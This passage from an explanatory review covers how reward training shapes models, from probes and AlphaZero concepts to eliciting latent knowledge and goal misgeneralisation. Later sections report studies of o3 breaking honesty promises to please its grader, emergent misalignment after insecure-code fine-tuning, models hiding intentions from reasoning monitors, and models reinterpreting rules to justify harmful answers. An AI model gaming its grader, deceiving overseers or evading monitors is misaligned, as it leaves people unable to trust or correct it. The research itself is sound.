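Allchin tested this on the remainder task with division by 5. At each step, the agent saw an extra symbol that identified the state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The auxiliary task was to predict this symbol before seeing it. Since seeing the symbol could help even without a prediction task, Allchin also trained agents that saw it but didn't have to predict it.

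| Condition | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Extra symbol always noise, with prediction | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Extra symbol sometimes informative, no prediction | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra symbol sometimes informative, with prediction | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the richer observations. The prediction loss added 0.03 to the reward and 0.09 to the probe gap. It helped more when agents trained on at most 32 symbols were given sequences of 65 to 128, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The first two rows average only three runs each, and results varied a lot between runs. Another five runs of the original task averaged a reward of 0.72 and a probe gap of 0.24, so the richer observations may have helped less than it appears from the table.

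Whether the auxiliary loss helps depends on its prediction target. On parity and division by 3, predicting the ordinary symbols didn't help, because the random symbols carry no information about the state. When the loss did lead agents to represent the state, they used it. Allchin edited the represented state in seven such agents, and their next action changed to match the new state 32% to 68% of the time, compared with at most 21% for random edits of the same size.

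Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, found larger benefits from other additions to a sparse reward. In this experiment, a "speaker" network sees examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sends eight symbols to a second network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid. The speaker is rewarded only for the second network's success. The pair solved 1.7% of new three-step rules when this reward also had to train the speaker's visual encoder, and 15.8% when the encoder came from self-supervised learning on the examples.

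That success also depended on introducing simple rules first. When training mixed all the rules from the start, the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved only 2.3%. This failure sustains itself because the second network ignores a message that carries no information, and then no change to the message can earn a reward. Adding a loss that favours messages that depend on the examples raised the score to 15.0% without changing the order of training. The problem never occurred with a different collection of rules, and Capone found no way to predict when it would occur.

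### Chess concepts from self-play

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess without seeing a human game. Its network learns from more than the result of each game, so it is a less extreme case of rich knowledge from a sparse reward than it seems. The result alone is a win, a draw or a loss, which is at most 1.6 bits.

Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search procedure then explores about 800 continuations, using the network to choose promising moves and evaluate the positions they lead to. How often the search tries each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. The network learns to match these as well as the final result:

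loss = −Σ π log p + error in v + penalty on large weights

Suppose the network gives three candidate moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search finds that the first move loses the queen and changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. These probabilities give the network a detailed target for this position, whoever wins the game. The extra information comes from the rules of chess, which the search uses to work out where each move leads. Self-play keeps the results uncertain and also supplies new positions as the program improves. AlphaZero's network also trained on far more data, about 4 billion positions including repeats, compared with about 7 million steps for each of Allchin's PPO agents.

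In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) computed the values of many chess concepts for positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. To find out what the network had learned, they trained linear probes to predict each concept from each of its 20 blocks of layers, at many points during the network's training. As controls, they ran the same probes on the raw board and on random targets.

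Many concepts were much easier to read from the network than from the board. Stockfish's overall score combines factors such as material, mobility and king safety. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in this score. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead instead of relying on the search for this.

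Threats and differences in material were easiest to read in early layers and then faded, so probing only the last layer would have missed them. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were hardly readable in any layer. Even when a probe succeeds, it doesn't show that the network uses the concept, and the probe may be reading something closely correlated with the concept instead.

A perfect fit to the game results wouldn't require most of these concepts, since the exact value of a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. But a network of this size can't calculate the exact value of most positions, and properties such as king safety help it make a good estimate. AlphaZero also had an easier problem than Allchin's agents in one respect, because its input shows the whole board. The network had to compute useful properties of the visible state but didn't have to remember a hidden one.

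Later work looked for concepts that human players lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method that extracts directions from AlphaZero's activations and keeps those that another network can learn from examples and that are not typical of human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied puzzles based on these concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them.

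### What reward changes inside a language model

Allchin's agents and AlphaZero started with random weights, but a language model already has rich representations when reinforcement learning begins. The experiments with TinyLoRA showed that a very small update can produce much of the improvement.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much reinforcement learning changes a model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a line break. They trained one dictionary on the original model and all its later versions, so they could follow each feature throughout training.

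In a short training run on mathematics problems, only about ten features of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem. Du and colleagues tested whether these changes caused the improvement by adding the strengthened features directly to the original model's activations.

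| Model | Correct and in the required format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the short run had mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly. With 2,000 more training steps, that accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which means the model got better at solving the problems. The dictionary may understate the changes behind such improvements, because it was trained on activations from the end of each question, before the model had written any of its solution.

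Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, starting from the same model and using the same mathematics problems. Fine-tuning created many features that the original model lacked and discarded many that it had. Reinforcement learning did much less of both. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B show a similar contrast:

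| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 77.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 |

This contrast fits Morris and colleagues' argument that training on worked solutions makes a model learn their incidental phrasing as well as the reasoning, while rewards reinforce only what helps it reach the answer.

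Shi and colleagues also identified 16 features that seemed to help the trained 7-billion-parameter model on questions outside mathematics. They tested these features on questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right. Removing the features made the trained model fail 20% to 44% of the questions, and strengthening them made the original model answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. They conclude that the original model had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. The size of the second effect is hard to judge because the questions are multiple-choice and the original model had got them all wrong, so almost any disturbance would correct some answers by chance.

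Allchin's tasks give a clearer example of a model that has knowledge before reward training. In a version written in ordinary language, a probe of Qwen2.5-3B identified the state of a seven-state counter 87% of the time before the model had any training on the task, compared with 14% by chance. Five of six training runs then reached nearly the best possible reward, but in four of them the reward later collapsed to below the level of random play. Allchin probed two of the collapsed models and could still read the state well above chance in both. Training on the reward changed how the models acted much more reliably than it changed what they represented.

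*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking how much the answer changes. It finds that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

### The base-model barrier

If a language model never produces a correct solution to a problem, a reward for correct solutions can't reinforce one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turn this observation into a theorem. In their model, a response y to a prompt x consists of N tokens, each chosen from k options, and only one response is correct. The reward r is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. The weights w change according to

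w ← w + η r ∇log p(y | x)

where η is the learning rate, so a failed attempt changes nothing. Practical methods also learn from failures by comparing several attempts at the same problem, but if every attempt fails, they have nothing to compare.

Let α be the probability that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) gives the correct response. The model needs 1/α attempts on average to earn one reward, or 100 attempts if α = 0.01. If the response has 20 tokens with 10 options each, a model that guesses at random has α = 10⁻²⁰ and would need 10²⁰ attempts on average.

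The overall error rate therefore depends on how the base model does on its worst prompts. Suppose α is at least 0.01 for 95% of prompts and about 10⁻²⁰ for the rest. Training can bring the error rate close to 5% with a manageable number of attempts, but reducing it to 1% could take around 10²⁰ attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile for a target error rate ε as the value of α that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. They prove that in the worst case, any method that learns only from rewards for complete responses needs a number of attempts proportional to 1 divided by this quantile. A better pretraining algorithm can't avoid the problem in general, because raising the quantile above the level of guessing takes about as many labelled examples as reaching the target error rate directly.

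Process rewards check the response after every token. A model that guesses then needs about 10 attempts to find each correct token, so a 20-token response takes about 200 attempts, instead of 10²⁰ when only complete responses are rewarded. In a simulation with 128-token responses, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² for 4 of 32 typical prompts. Rewards for complete responses left these probabilities near zero, while process rewards raised them. The theorem assumes that the process rewards are accurate, which may be hard to achieve for real reasoning.

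The proof of this barrier keeps the network's features fixed and trains only the readout, so it doesn't cover changes in representation. It also describes the worst case, where practice on easier prompts doesn't help with the hardest ones. But real problems often share skills, so training on some can raise α on others.

In a test on real models, Qwen3-8B and its base model each made 64 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, and both failed every attempt at some of them. This result is consistent with the barrier but can't establish it, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

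### New abilities from old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Du and colleagues found evidence of greater reliability in 29 school-level problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every problem at least once when given 64 attempts at each, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Because it could already solve these problems fairly often, the result doesn't show what longer training does on harder ones.

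Training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but sometimes lowered the share of problems the model could solve in many attempts. The model can lose rare solutions as it concentrates on its most successful approaches. The paper argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its original limits by making the reward informative on problems it would otherwise never solve.

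*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities by making it more reliable at steps it can already perform. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole solution is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, so it would practically never earn a reward. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance of completing the whole solution rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

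## Whether feedback on behaviour can fix a model's goals or honesty

Developers also use labels and rewards to try to make models honest and give them the intended goals. This feedback is based on what a model does, but honesty and goals also concern why the model does it. Two models can behave identically in training for different reasons. This is another case of underspecification, and it is difficult because people may be unable to check the situations where the two would behave differently.

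### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem for honesty with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A predictor network receives video from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. The vault then carries out the actions whose predicted video people like best. Some actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but the video itself looks fine.

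We could extract this information by adding a second output, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can give reliable answers only for situations they understand, so we would train the reporter on those. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude from them.

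| Situation | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Clumsy theft in front of the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft hidden by a tampered camera | In the room | Gone | In the room |

If the training data contain only situations like the first two, both reporters have the same loss. Adding the third situation with the person's label would favour the human simulator, because only it reproduces the person's mistake. An ordinary probe avoids this problem when researchers know the true value of the variable, but here nobody knows it in the cases that matter.

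One proposed fix is to have a person operate the machinery, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the tampering. A reporter that imitates this observer will disagree with the operator's label, while the direct translator will agree with it.

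The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it fails if the vault finds an attack that no person would understand, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an obscure property of transistors. Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to improve people's understanding, but find that a similar reporter could imitate a person with that improved understanding.

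"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method as soon as it finds one plausible way for the method to fail. Its counterexamples therefore show that the labels don't determine an honest reporter, not that gradient descent would produce a dishonest one. The report says simple training might well produce an honest reporter, since the predictor has already learned to model the situation. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

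### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Behaviour leaves an agent's goals similarly ambiguous. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function an agent is maximising from its behaviour. This reverses the problem of recovering a world model from an agent with known goals. Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithms for this assume that the agent acts optimally. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determined exactly which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data.

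One change that never affects which behaviour is best is potential shaping. We choose a number Φ(s) for every state, with zero for states that end the episode, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ to

r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot has to go from a starting room through a hallway to an exit, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 1 for the hallway and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
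|---|---|---|
| Start to hallway | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hallway to exit | 1 | 0 |
| Hallway back to start | 0 | −1 |
| Staying in the hallway | 0 | −0.1 |

No observation of the robot's behaviour could tell us which reward function it is maximising, even though the shaped one seems to describe a robot that likes entering hallways and doesn't care about exits. The route to the exit has a return of 0.9 under both functions. Entering the hallway and going back has a return of 0 under both, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Staying in the hallway forever also has a return of 0 under both, because the small losses in the shaped reward eventually cancel the initial gain.

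How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data:

| Unlimited data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with errors that become rarer as they become more costly | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with similar errors | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
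| Comparisons of parts of episodes, with similar errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Errors help because we can infer from their frequency how much the returns of two episodes differ. If people always picked the better episode, their choices would reveal only the order of the returns. In the standard model of errors, with its noise setting at 1, people pick the better episode 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not err in this pattern, in which case the inferred rewards could be wrong.

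Most of this ambiguity is harmless if we use the inferred reward to train an agent in the same environment, but it can matter a great deal in a different one. Suppose a step north on a slippery floor succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for succeeding and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for succeeding and 4 for slipping, so the two functions imply the same behaviour on that floor. On a dry floor, where the step always succeeds, the step earns 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from behaviour can take essentially any value for actions whose effects have changed. Watching the agent on both floors would reduce the ambiguity.

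### The agent that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity arises when training an agent, even if the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so an agent whose goal was to reach the coin would earn the same reward as one whose goal was to go right.

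The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

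The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, since both goals fitted the training levels. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

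In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice is consistent with the training reward, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line. A third agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

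### Whether agents come to want reward

None of these agents seems to have pursued reward for its own sake. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we shouldn't generally expect agents to. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the reward, the robot's network was detecting rubbish and controlling its arm, so training strengthens those computations. Training strengthens a thought like "this will get me a reward" only if the robot was already having that thought and it contributed to the action. The robot might later learn that it could press the button itself, but by then it cares about clearing rubbish, and pressing the button repeatedly would train it to stop caring about that.

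The argument is meant for policy gradient methods, in which the network does not need to receive the reward as an input. It is weaker for agents that choose actions by comparing predicted rewards. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes the writer Gwern's reply that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible.

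Even if training doesn't favour reward over the things that accompany it, an agent could still learn to seek reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that seeking reward, following learned habits and pursuing some unrelated long-term goal can all produce high-scoring behaviour. Which of these an agent learns then depends on which is easiest to learn. Unlike a robot with random starting weights, which has no concept of reward, a language model has usually been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner says in the essay that he hasn't analysed this case. He also concedes that training on many different tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, which helps with all of them, more than habits that help with only one.

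*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this reply. The researchers studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. To change what the model believed about its grader (the program that scores its answers), they fine-tuned copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in another's, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then worked on coding tasks in which it could keep a promise to be honest or break it to complete the task.

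| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would show the opposite pattern. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed relatively little. They had first tested the method on models trained to please a particular authority, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority every time.

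These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning only strengthens habits related to the task, but they don't show that o3 values reward above everything else. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. The promise test doesn't offer that choice, because the model that breaks its promise also completes the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to some other end.

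Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests the model was using it.

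### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments show more directly how the effect of training depends on what a model already represents. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

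The training examples are consistent with both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and a model that is malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models move towards the second because they perceive malicious intent in the examples. Tan and colleagues also found that a model became somewhat misaligned when they fine-tuned it on harmless examples of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect.

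They then kept the responses the same and changed only the training prompts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. With the original prompts, the model learned to do both, even on unrelated questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the reverse effect. This technique is called inoculation prompting. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere.

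Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the error is 0.99 and training makes a large change. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.95, the error is only 0.05 and training makes little change to the model's tendency to speak Spanish. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model continues to learn to write in capitals.

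The explanation requires the model to understand the instruction, and the evidence supports this. A prompt with similar wording that didn't mention flaws in the code failed to prevent misalignment. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". The Bob prompt then worked about as well for inoculation as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, though the Alice prompt was less effective than an explicit instruction to use capitals. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same technique, found that the prompts that most strongly produced an unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning were the best at preventing it.

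Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the activations that test questions produced before fine-tuning and could predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. The model's representations already contained information about where the broad change would appear, so the narrow data evidently didn't determine that change alone.

Good behaviour after these treatments can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like code.

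| Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code. Similarly, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back in inoculated models, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the training responses came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

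### What the remedies can settle

More varied training situations distinguish between goals that lead to different actions in those situations. A few randomly placed coins are enough to separate wanting the coin from wanting to go right. But the variation sometimes has to be wide. An agent that had to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. The new situations may not need rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to generalise correctly by continuing to learn on levels with moved coins, without rewards on those levels.

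More varied scenarios can't distinguish a model that does what developers want from one that does what the grader rewards if the grader scores every scenario. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the grader correctly will do well in all of them. More scenarios also can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator if people's conclusions still supply all the labels. The mixtures of secure and insecure behaviour show another risk, that a model may learn to misbehave only in certain situations instead of learning not to misbehave at all.

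Requiring a model's answers to be consistent across situations can expose errors that no single answer reveals. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the camera catches the thief's shadow in only one. A human simulator would report only that theft, and a person who saw both answers might become suspicious. The consistency requirement therefore rules out reporters that consider each situation separately. Christiano and colleagues worry that a reporter could instead learn to give whatever set of answers looks consistent to people. They suspect this is possible but aren't sure it would be easier than answering honestly.

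Training on internal activations can, in principle, separate models that give the same answers by different computations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor may compute earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that rely on late activations.

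"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the counterexample of a skilled thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, a reporter can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the thief takes it, so the dishonest answer is available earlier than the honest one. The paper describes similar problems with penalties on complexity and computing time, but considers the penalty on computing time more promising because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

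Penalising what a monitor detects may also teach a model to avoid detection. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an experiment in which training against a monitor of written reasoning taught models to hide their intentions. Training against a monitor of activations might have the same effect.

Training on stated reasons addresses a different ambiguity, which is how a rule applies to cases the examples don't cover. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb fits both a rule against certain words and a rule against helping people cause harm. An explanation can indicate which rule the developers meant. But a model can learn to repeat a reason without acting on it.

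Khursheed and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third based the other rules on American interests. When asked to explain their choices, the models trained with reasons gave the reasons they had learned. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

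| Model | Harmful answers after 60 steps | Harmful answers that followed an argument that the rules didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 34% |
| Trained on the rules | 60% | 92% |

After 120 steps, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers about as often as the original model, and the reasons they had learned made little difference. They resisted at first, but a model trained without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule didn't cause even the initial delay. In many of their arguments, the models reinterpreted the rules, for example by describing a home-made blade as "just a small weapon".

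Earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues cite had better results. Explaining the values behind rules helped good behaviour carry over to new situations and made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them. The results may differ because Khursheed and colleagues went on to reward their models for breaking the rules, so the reward conflicted with the reasons the models had been given.
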